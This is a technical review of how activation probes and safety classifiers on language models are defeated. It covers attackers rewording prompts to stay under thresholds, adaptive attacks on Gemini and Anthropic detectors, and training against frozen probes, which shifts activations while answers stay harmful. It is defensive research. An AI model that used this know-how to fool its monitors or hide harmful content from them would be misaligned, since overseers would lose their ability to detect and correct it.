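# Attacker-driven and training-induced obfuscation of a model's internal representations

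## Reading a model's activations, and two ways the reading can be defeated

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations from the text it is given. AI developers now fit small classifiers that read these activations and flag conversations about harmful topics, such as building a weapon. Some developers also train models on the classifiers' scores. These techniques are representation-level safety methods, which use the model's internal representation of a text instead of relying only on its outputs. An attacker can defeat them by writing an input that keeps the classifier from detecting harmful content. Training can also defeat them by changing the model so that the content no longer shows up in the activations the classifier reads.

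### Activations and probes

A model is a stack of layers. Google's open Gemma 3 models have between 26 and 62. For every token, each layer adds its own contribution to a list of numbers and passes the list on. The list at one layer and one token position is called the activation, written h. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, it is 4,096 numbers long. The weights are the billions of parameters that determine how each layer computes. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same across conversations, while the activations change with every input.

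One reason to read a model's activations is that its text may mislead. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) suggests that a deceptive model probably has to represent its deception internally, even when its answers don't reveal it. The other reason is that reading activations takes almost no extra compute, since the model computes them anyway. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) came close to the accuracy of a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

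A detector is any classifier that reads activations and scores them for some property. A probe is a small detector, often a linear one, fitted to labelled examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a typical recipe. Tsatsos took 450 prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe, many of them sharing the same alarming words (killing a computer process, killing a person). He ran each prompt through a model, recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens, which left one list h and one label per prompt. A standard statistical procedure, logistic regression, then found a list of weights w and an offset b such that the score

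z = w·h + b

comes out high for unsafe prompts and low for safe ones. The product w·h means multiplying each number in h by its counterpart in w and adding up the results. A score of zero corresponds to an estimated probability of one half.

An example with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows how little of h the score retains. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the activation (4, 3) also scores 8 − 3 − 1 = 4. The scores match because the two activations differ by (1, 2), which is at right angles to w. With 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions leave the score unchanged. The model's later layers receive all of h, but the probe reduces it to one number, so two activations that lead to the same answer need not get the same score. Both kinds of failure depend on this difference between what the later layers receive and what the probe measures.

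The direction w may also represent something other than the property named on the label, because the fitting procedure picks whatever direction separates the examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted probes to examples in which an instruction told the model either to be honest or to lie. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probes detected these just as well as the real lies, so they may well have learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than the lying itself.

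### Thresholds, and what AUROC leaves out

A detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a chosen threshold. That threshold determines the true positive rate, which is the share of bad cases the detector catches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either. At a threshold of zero, Tsatsos's probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts in a second collection, OR-Bench, but also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous.

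No company could run a monitor like that on ordinary traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, even a 1% false positive rate means about a hundred false alarms for every harmful request. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their thresholds with a formula that counts a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that flags 0.05% of production traffic.

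Research papers mostly report a different number, the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose three bad cases score 9, 8 and 4, and four harmless ones score 5, 3, 2 and 1. The bad case scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With the threshold at 6, the detector catches two of the three bad cases and raises no false alarms.

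If every score drops by 4, as might happen when the developer updates the model, the bad cases score 5, 4 and 0, and the harmless ones score 1, −1, −2 and −3. The order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the detector now catches none of the bad cases because no score reaches 6.

Something close to this happens in practice. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which had lower scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found the gap at higher AUROCs too. A monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined activations with features of the text, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those requests at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%. Another monitor, which predicted whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction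 planted in a tool output it had just read, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases at the 5% threshold.

A change of unit partly explains that last result. The AUROC was calculated over single attempts, while the false-alarm budget applied to whole cases of up to ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one, so the threshold must be very high to limit false alarms across whole cases. Gao also had only 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum he wanted, so the exact zero is unreliable. Still, an operator who had seen only the AUROC of 0.92 would have installed a useless alarm.

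Moving the threshold repairs the detector if it still ranks inputs correctly, but no threshold will help if the AUROC has fallen towards 0.5.

### Three uses of activations in safety

Probes began as a diagnostic tool for researchers, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) observes that people increasingly also use probe-like techniques to control models.

Monitoring deployed models is the most established use of reading activations. Google runs probes on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI similarly monitors its own models during training and evaluation, with activation probes as the first layer and reviewing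 models as the second.

A developer can also train a model by acting on its activations directly. Circuit breakers, a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, do this without a probe. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) explains that, on harmful text, the training objective pushes the new activations to lie at right angles to the old ones, which disrupts the computation that would have produced the harmful answer. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a second term in the objective, which keeps the activations on harmless text close to where they were.

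The third use turns a detector's scores into a training signal. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried two versions on a small model. One included the probe's toxicity estimate directly in the training loss. In the other, the probe scored five candidate answers to each prompt, and training taught the model to prefer the lowest-scoring answer to the highest-scoring one. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probe scores as rewards in reinforcement learning to teach a model to retract or correct its own false claims. They computed the scores from the activations of the frozen original model rather than those of the model being trained. In November 2026 their company, Goodfire, announced a further application, using a probe to penalise a model for cheating on maths puzzles (Booth, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control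 AI's Behavior*, TIME).

Wehner and Fritz worry that Goodhart's law applies to this third use, meaning that a measure may stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

### Obfuscation, improvement and plain error

If a detector used to flag a certain kind of request and no longer does, we cannot tell why from its score alone. Someone also has to judge the model's answers by a standard that does not depend on the detector.

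If the answers are still harmful, this is obfuscation, meaning that the unwanted behaviour or content remains while the detector's score falls below its alarm threshold. The definition depends on the threshold, not the AUROC, so the toy detector above, with every score down by 4, would count as obfuscation even though resetting the threshold would fix the detector.

If a model has stopped giving harmful answers, it has improved, and the detector is right not to flag it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an example. A version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with step-by-step instructions. After training against probes that the experimenters kept updating, the model read "bomb" as food slang and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

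Ordinary detector error is a different case, because the detector never worked on text unlike its training examples. Kramár and colleagues trained a plain linear probe on short prompts. It missed 13.7% of short attack prompts and 99.1% of those that came with very long stretches of computer code. Nobody had searched for a way past this probe. It averages its score over all tokens, so a few harmful lines barely change the average over hundreds of thousands. Kumar's deception probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but on the largest model they fell to chance when the answers came in styles such as pirate talk or mock Shakespeare. Adding four such styles to the training examples brought the AUROC on four other styles back to about 0.98, which shows that the activations still contained the information and the original training sample was too narrow.

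The line between error and obfuscation is not sharp, because a user who learns of such a blind spot can attack the detector by deliberately writing text that exploits it.

### Four questions that separate the two kinds

Obfuscation can come from the input or from the weights, and the rest follows from that.

| | Attacker-driven obfuscation | Training-induced obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The input. The weights stay fixed. | The weights. |
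| Who or what does the searching? | A person, or a program the person runs. | The training algorithm, as it adjusts the weights towards a lower loss or a higher reward. |
| When? | At the time of use. | During training, usually before any user arrives. |
| Which later inputs does it affect? | Those built with the same trick. | Ordinary ones too, including those of users who have never heard of the detector. |

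Unlike an attacker, the training algorithm in the second row has no intention of evading the detector. It lowers the detector's score either because the score is part of the loss or reward, or by accident. Accidents can happen because any training can change how a model encodes a concept. This change, called representation drift, can make a probe out of date even when no detector was used in training.

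In attacker-driven obfuscation, a user might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, get flagged by the detector, and reword the request until the score stays under the threshold and the model still gives a usable answer. The model and the detector don't change, so the detector still flags the next person who asks the plain question. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attempt such attacks on Anthropic's system for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in the detail that an unprotected model would give. Such testing covers misuse by outsiders. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's system nor Google's deals with evasion that arises from reinforcement learning.

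*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives an example of training that defeats a probe. In another run with the same refusal-stripped Llama model, the experimenters kept the probe frozen and trained the model's weights to move the activations on its own answers to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The activations moved as intended, but a separate grader that saw only the text of the answers still rated them as highly harmful. Anyone could then have gotten a harmful answer from that model with a plainly worded request, without the probe flagging it.

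## Inputs chosen to get past a fixed detector

A user of a deployed model cannot change its weights or its detector, so an attacker has only the text of the prompt to work with. Write p for the prompt, s(p) for the detector's score on the activations that p and the model's answer produce, and T for the alarm threshold. The attacker's problem is then to

find p such that the answer to p is harmful and s(p) ≤ T.

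The attacker needs one text that both keeps the detector's score low and gets a harmful answer from the model. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A request for a cake recipe keeps the score low, and a direct request for a nerve agent gets a harmful answer from a model that doesn't refuse.

### Counting an attacker's successes

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) measures attack success by the evasion rate, the share of harmful answers that the detector fails to flag at a fixed false positive rate.

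The evasion rate doesn't account for how often the model answers or how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose a disguised request draws a harmful answer in one try out of ten, and the detector misses a fifth of those answers. Then 2% of tries succeed, and an attacker with a hundred independent tries has an 87% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account at the first flagged answer, the chance drops to about 20%, because the attacker succeeds only if the detector misses the first harmful answer. Aremu and colleagues score their attackers by this stricter rule.

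They also define an attack as adaptive if its builder ran candidate texts through the detector, or a similar one, and used the scores to choose among them. Rewording a request after the model refuses does not count, because a refusal reveals something about the model but nothing about the detector. The same technique can therefore be adaptive in one experiment and non-adaptive in another, so comparing two evasion rates requires checking how each experiment's attacks were built.

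### What limits the search

Typing text gives much less control over activations than editing them directly. Researchers with access to a model's internals often "steer" it by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations to change its behaviour, for instance to switch off refusals. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt can produce the steered activations.

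The proof uses the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces. This distance is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, and randomly initialized weights fall in that set with probability zero. Training for a finite number of steps does not change this. Even if someone chooses the numbers added in steering to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

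So making a model misbehave by steering it is poor evidence that a user could get the same result by typing a prompt. The theorem is little reassurance about detectors, though, because it concerns exact matches, and an attacker needs only a prompt that gets a harmful answer and scores below T. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts for an attacker to try.

A second obstacle is that the attacker may not have the detector. If the provider uses a publicly available one, the attacker can search for a working prompt on a private copy and send only the finished prompt, which works the same way on the real system. Aremu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a secret key. They lightly fine-tuned a model so that its activations on harmful answers point towards a random direction known only to the provider. A KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities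 from moving away from those of the original, preserved its ordinary behaviour. The detector measures how closely the activations line up with the secret direction. An attacker who knows everything except the key has to practise on detectors with other keys.

At a 1% false positive rate, attacks that the researchers built using such stand-ins evaded every other monitor they tested at least 79% of the time, and the secret key cut the evasion rate by more than half. However, the keyed detector still missed between 34% and 68% of the harmful answers across four families of attack that made no use of the detector.

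Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right when asked plainly. With two disguises that had worked against an older Anthropic safeguard, accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%, where guessing would average 25%. An attacker who wants a working recipe for a weapon gains little from a model that is so often wrong. But the gap between the two disguises worried the researchers, who took it as a sign that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

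A careful test measures how harmful the answer is as well as whether the model refused. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many marking criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Kramár and colleagues, in their work on Gemini, required the answer to be at least as harmful as the one a version without safety training gave to the original, undisguised request.

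### Training a model to withstand the search

Two methods from 2024 change the model so that fewer inputs achieve the attacker's goal. Both act on activations during training, and the weights stay fixed afterward.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reasoned that a model has to represent a harmful answer internally to write it, and that this representation does not depend on the attack used. Disrupting that representation should therefore stop even attacks that nobody has seen yet.

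Their main technique, representation rerouting, is the comparison with a frozen copy outlined earlier. With h₀ for an activation in the frozen copy and h for the matching one in the new model, its two losses are:

on harmful text: L_harm = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

on benign text: L_keep = ‖h₀ − h‖

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If h₀ = (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and so a high loss, while (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 and no loss. The "max" keeps the loss at 0 when the cosine is negative, so turning the activation past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. On benign text, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations.

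Training minimises c₁·L_harm + c₂·L_keep. At the start c₂ is zero and all the weight is on disruption, and by the end the two coefficients are equal. The harmful examples mostly contain harmful answers without the requests that led to them. If the requests were included, a model that already refuses would prepare a refusal and never reach the internal state that training is meant to disrupt.

Zou and colleagues tested the result under ten conditions, from plain harmful requests to direct manipulation of the model's internals. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss on standard tests of ability. But Llama's refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

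Zou and colleagues also tested plain monitoring. They fitted probes on the same training data, stopped an answer as soon as a probe scored any token as harmful, and set the threshold so that the probes refused about as many WildChat requests as the circuit breakers did. Across five of the conditions, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe and 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% with circuit breakers. The probes did worse despite having an easier test, since Zou and colleagues point out that their attackers did not know about the probes or optimise against them.

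Latent adversarial training starts from a different idea: let the training algorithm play the attacker, and give it more power than a real attacker has. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into its early layers f, which turn an input x into activations, and its later layers g, which turn activations into an output. The objective is

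min over weights of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where y is the output the developer wants and L is the loss for departing from it. The inner maximum looks for the most damaging change δ to the activations, with ε as the limit on its size. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of that change.

Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever 3h₁ + 4h₂ exceeds 10. The activation (2, 2) gives 14, so the model refuses. A change of length 1 can lower the sum by up to 5, to 9, so the model no longer refuses. The inner step finds that change, and the outer step then adjusts the weights until the model refuses despite it.

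Casper and colleagues did not expect real attackers to edit activations, and they noted that many of the changed activations correspond to no real input. The method is attractive because, if training worked perfectly, the model would behave well on every prompt whose activations lay within ε of a training example's, including prompts nobody had thought of. There would be no such guarantee for prompts whose activations lay further away, and these may well include disguised prompts that look nothing like the training data.

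In their experiments, training on changed activations usually balanced accuracy and robustness better than training on changed inputs. But the advantage was only about 1% on a text classification task, and some settings made a language model more susceptible to a trigger planted in its training data.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, narrowed the inner search from any change that hurts the model to changes that make a particular harmful answer likely. They applied the changes only at the prompt's tokens, at four layers spread through the network, with a separate size limit at each layer. Six kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded between 8.6% and 48.8% of the time before training, and between 0% and 6.8% afterwards. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.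 The researchers found the trained model difficult to attack by hand, but they still discovered prompts that worked.

Adaptive attacks later got past defences of this kind, and Kramár and colleagues cite evidence that such attacks can bypass most existing guardrails.

### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Companies have since put more effort into detectors that run alongside the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, uses a linear probe that reads activations from every layer while the model writes its answer. The probe has to judge each exchange as it unfolds, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text. If training treats every token alike, it pushes the probe to flag that harmless opening as suspicious.

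Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They average the score over the last 16 tokens, so that one stray token cannot raise an alarm, and they weight the loss towards the places where the averaged score is highest. With z_t for the averaged score at token t and y for the label, the loss is

Σ w_t · ℓ(z_t, y), where w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u)

and ℓ is the ordinary logistic loss, which is large when the probe is confidently wrong. Take three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 4. If the exchange is harmful, equal weights give a loss of about 2.7, because the two low scores count as mistakes. The weighted loss is only 0.02, since nearly all the weight falls on the one high score, which is correct. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 4.0, against 1.35 with equal weights. The probe can thus stay quiet through an innocent opening at no cost, and pays heavily for a false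 alarm. That suits a live system, in which a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

The researchers compared designs on a static dataset of about 7,000 exchanges from human testers' earlier attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%, nearly as low as against a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model that reads the text of the exchange. Using fewer layers made the probe worse.

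Averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's worked better than either alone, and much better than combining two text classifiers. Two text classifiers tended to miss the same attacks, but the probe and the text classifier made more independent errors, so a disguise that lowered one score often left the other high. Cunningham and colleagues chose each combination's weights on the same data they used to evaluate it, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

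The probe screens every exchange first, so an attacker who stays under its threshold has to evade only the probe, not the text classifier. Anthropic therefore set that threshold low. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in every 110 exchanges sent to the classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check Anthropic has since added, in which the model assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds.

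Recorded attacks do not adapt to a new detector, so Anthropic also paid people to attack each version of the system live, with bounties of up to $35,000. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
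| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The 1,700 hours of testing mentioned earlier (1,736 by Anthropic's estimate) were spent on the final system. Testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find.

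This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. At the two-classifier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, so finding only one is unremarkable. Even at the oldest system's rate, the average would be 3.7, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The system's clearest improvement over the two-classifier system is its lower cost.

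Some attackers are also more capable than bounty hunters. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system, but expert testers outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the final system, but they warn that ordinary software bugs created vulnerabilities during development that no improvement to a classifier would have fixed.

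The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it depends on how cautious Anthropic chooses to be. When Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters so strictly that asking "What is protein?" moved a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

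### Long inputs and rewritten requests

Google DeepMind's probes on Gemini have to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble the everyday work of security professionals. Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that they could train on short prompts and use on inputs of up to a million tokens. The plain averaging probe had failed on such long inputs.

The obvious remedy, taking the highest score anywhere in the input, raises the risk of false alarms on long inputs because any one of a million harmless tokens could score high by accident. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues average within windows of ten tokens and take the highest window. Their method builds on an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

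| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Recorded jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
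| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The windows reduced the miss rate on long inputs from 87.9% to 3.0%, nearly as good as training on long inputs directly, which cost 22 times as much. But they didn't help against rewritten attacks. The same probe missed 2.4% of recorded jailbreaks but 42.5% of the requests that another model had rewritten to get past the monitor. The only probe in the table that missed few of these rewritten requests also raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless inputs.

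The rewriting was mild compared with what a determined human attacker might do. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, following an instruction. The researchers had tuned this instruction with an automatic search, which raised the rate of successful attacks from 20% to 26%. They had first built an attacker that received feedback over ten rounds on whether it had got past the monitor and the model, but to their surprise, ten separate first attempts worked better. A skilled person with more time could presumably do better than either, so the miss rate against such a person is probably higher than 42.5%.

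Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and that doing so may be impossible. Google deployed the probes anyway, which makes sense for a cheap first layer. Using the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the remaining inputs, about 8%, gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Google's miss rate of 42.5% and Anthropic's finding of no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours are compatible because the two companies measured different things. Google counted single requests that got past a detector that reads only the user's input. Anthropic looked for one method that gets detailed answers to each of eight questions and gets past a system that also reads the model's output. An attack could succeed in Google's test and fail in Anthropic's. The subject matters too, since fewer harmless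 requests resemble a request to build a nerve agent than resemble a request to find a weakness in some code.

### One set of weights, and the attacks tried

Each of these figures measures how one detector, on one model, performed against one set of attacks, and a different set can change the figure a great deal. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a 2026 audit of activation probes and guard models, tested a detector by using it to choose the best of several answers. A fixed attack made no measurable difference to the quality of the choices, but an adaptive attack with full access to the detector broke it. Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked a reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only one technique, and attackers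 can use others.

Results can differ just as much between models. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two fixed kinds and 65% of adaptive attacks, which the experimenters had selected for their low probe scores. A probe of the same type on a Mistral model caught none of the adaptive attacks.

Changing the protected model matters less for a classifier that reads only text. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this when they compare systems that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they cite earlier evidence that the classifier largely determines how robust the system is. The argument is weaker for a probe, which reads the protected model's activations, and weaker still for circuit breakers, which build the defence into the model's weights. Anthropic ran the recorded attacks against a probe on Claude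 Sonnet 4, then fitted another to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the live test. The 1,736 hours of attacks therefore tested only the Sonnet 4.5 probe, and a probe for the next model would need its own testing.

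## Training that passes gradients through a detector

A developer who trains a model against a probe has far more control over the model's activations than an attacker who can only type prompts. In gradient descent, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the loss includes the probe's score, this calculation runs back through the probe into the model, and each update changes the weights in the way that lowers the score fastest. The score can fall because the model stops writing harmful answers or because it writes the same answers with different activations.

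### From the score to the weights

Take the linear probe from earlier, with score z = w·h + b, and a loss that reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower:

L = max(0, 1 + z)

The model first writes an answer, and the text of that answer then stays fixed. The training program records the activation h at the probe's layer for each token and computes L. As long as z is above −1, L rises and falls one for one with z, and the gradient of z with respect to h is simply w. With θ for the model's weights, the chain rule gives

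∂L/∂θ = w · ∂h/∂θ

where ∂h/∂θ is the effect of each weight on the activation. Training therefore pushes the activation straight back along w.

The toy probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1 gave the activation (3, 1) a score of 4, so the loss is 5. The smallest change that brings the loss to zero is to subtract w, which moves the activation to (1, 2) and lowers the score to −1. The activation's component along the direction (1, 2), which is perpendicular to w, stays the same. If the later layers take the harmful content from that direction, the model gives the same answer as before, but the probe no longer flags the activation.

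The loss makes this outcome easy because it depends only on activations, not on what the answer says. The probe term also never adjusts the layers after the probe, since an activation at layer 19 depends only on the layers up to 19. The model's behaviour changes only if the later layers produce a different output from the shifted activation.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that gradient descent generally takes the easiest path. If a model can do well in training only by evading the probe, the probe has to withstand everything gradient descent can do to it. If the model can do just as well by behaving as the developer wants, evading the probe only has to be harder than changing the behaviour, which Nanda considers a much easier requirement to meet. In a February 2026 essay,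 Goodfire similarly attributed many failures to methods that work against what gradient descent is teaching the model.

### Three ways for the content to move

How hard it is to repair an evaded probe depends on how the activations moved.

In a translation, the activations for harmful and harmless text all shift by the same amount. Every score falls equally (by 4 in the earlier example), so resetting the threshold repairs the probe.

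A rotation changes the direction that separates harmful from harmless text in the model's activations. Suppose the old probe pointed exactly along the line between the two groups' average activations. After a 30-degree rotation, it still measures 87% of the gap between them (the cosine of the angle). After 60 degrees it measures half the gap, and after 90 degrees it measures none, so changing its threshold doesn't help. Small rotations may do little harm. Tsatsos found that his probes still worked on successors of the models he had fitted them to, even though the direction for harmfulness had rotated. After a large rotation, the developer has to fit a new linear probe.

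Training can stretch a model's representations as well as rotate them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued training some small models and found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. He then fitted a linear map with an offset to paired activations from before and after this training, without using labels. The map restored the probes in all nine cases he tried. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the repair, and the rest required stretching some directions relative to others.

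A re-encoding keeps the content in the activations but in a form that no linear probe can detect. Suppose harmful texts have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two numbers is 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, so it separates the groups. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two numbers, and any such sum ranks the texts no better than chance.

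Both groups in this example have the same average activation, (0, 0). *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual logistic loss. A linear classifier's average convex loss on a group is never lower than its loss at the group's average activation. If the groups share one average, a constant guess equal to the classifier's output at that point does at least as well as the classifier.

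*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover AUROC. If three harmful texts score 1, 1 and −2 and every harmless text scores 0, both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 2/3.

Non-linear detectors may still work after a model re-encodes information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) showed in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that non-linear classifiers could partly recover attributes such as gender from a model's activations even after fine-tuning meant to remove them. This makes it harder to protect privacy but easier to keep monitoring a model.

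Training can also erase content. Dingeto believes this happened when he trained models to bring their activations closer to lossy reconstructions of those activations, because newly fitted probes lost accuracy too. His probes were linear, so they could also have failed because the content was re-encoded in a nonlinear form, though training toward a lossy reconstruction could plausibly erase it.

### Frozen probes and updated probes

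*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and institutes in Tübingen, tested what happens in practice. Its training loss is

L = L_probe + β · L_KL

L_probe is the hinge loss from above, max(0, 1 + z), averaged over the tokens of the model's own answers. If there are several probes, L_probe is the sum of their losses. L_KL penalizes KL divergence between the model and the original on ordinary, harmless exchanges. The coefficient β was 4 or 16, depending on the model.

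For harmfulness, the experimenters trained two models that readily gave harmful answers: the refusal-stripped Llama 3 8B described earlier and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. They fitted the layer-19 probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from the public BeaverTails dataset. For honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers, with probes on layers 20 to 35. They fitted these probes to examples in which a model was instructed to deceive. At each training step, the model answered 16 new prompts, half from each class, and the loss pushed its activations on all 16 answers towards the harmless or honest side.

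The experimenters used either a single linear probe or a set of probes that raised an alarm if any one of them fired. Most of the harmfulness runs with a set used 16 non-linear probes.

No term in this loss rewards a harmful answer. The KL penalty applies only to harmless exchanges, so the model incurs no penalty for becoming harmless. By Nanda's argument, this should be a favourable case for the probe.

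Training against frozen probes drove the probe loss to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of detector. Harmfulness was measured with StrongREJECT, which automatically grades from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request. The activations had mostly shifted together in one direction. Average probe scores on harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary, but the two groups remained separable.

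A common shift is probably even easier to learn than better behaviour. The loss also acts on answers to harmless prompts, so it doesn't stop the two groups from moving together. The later layers can also subtract a constant shift, and the KL penalty encourages this because it rewards the model for answering ordinary questions as before.

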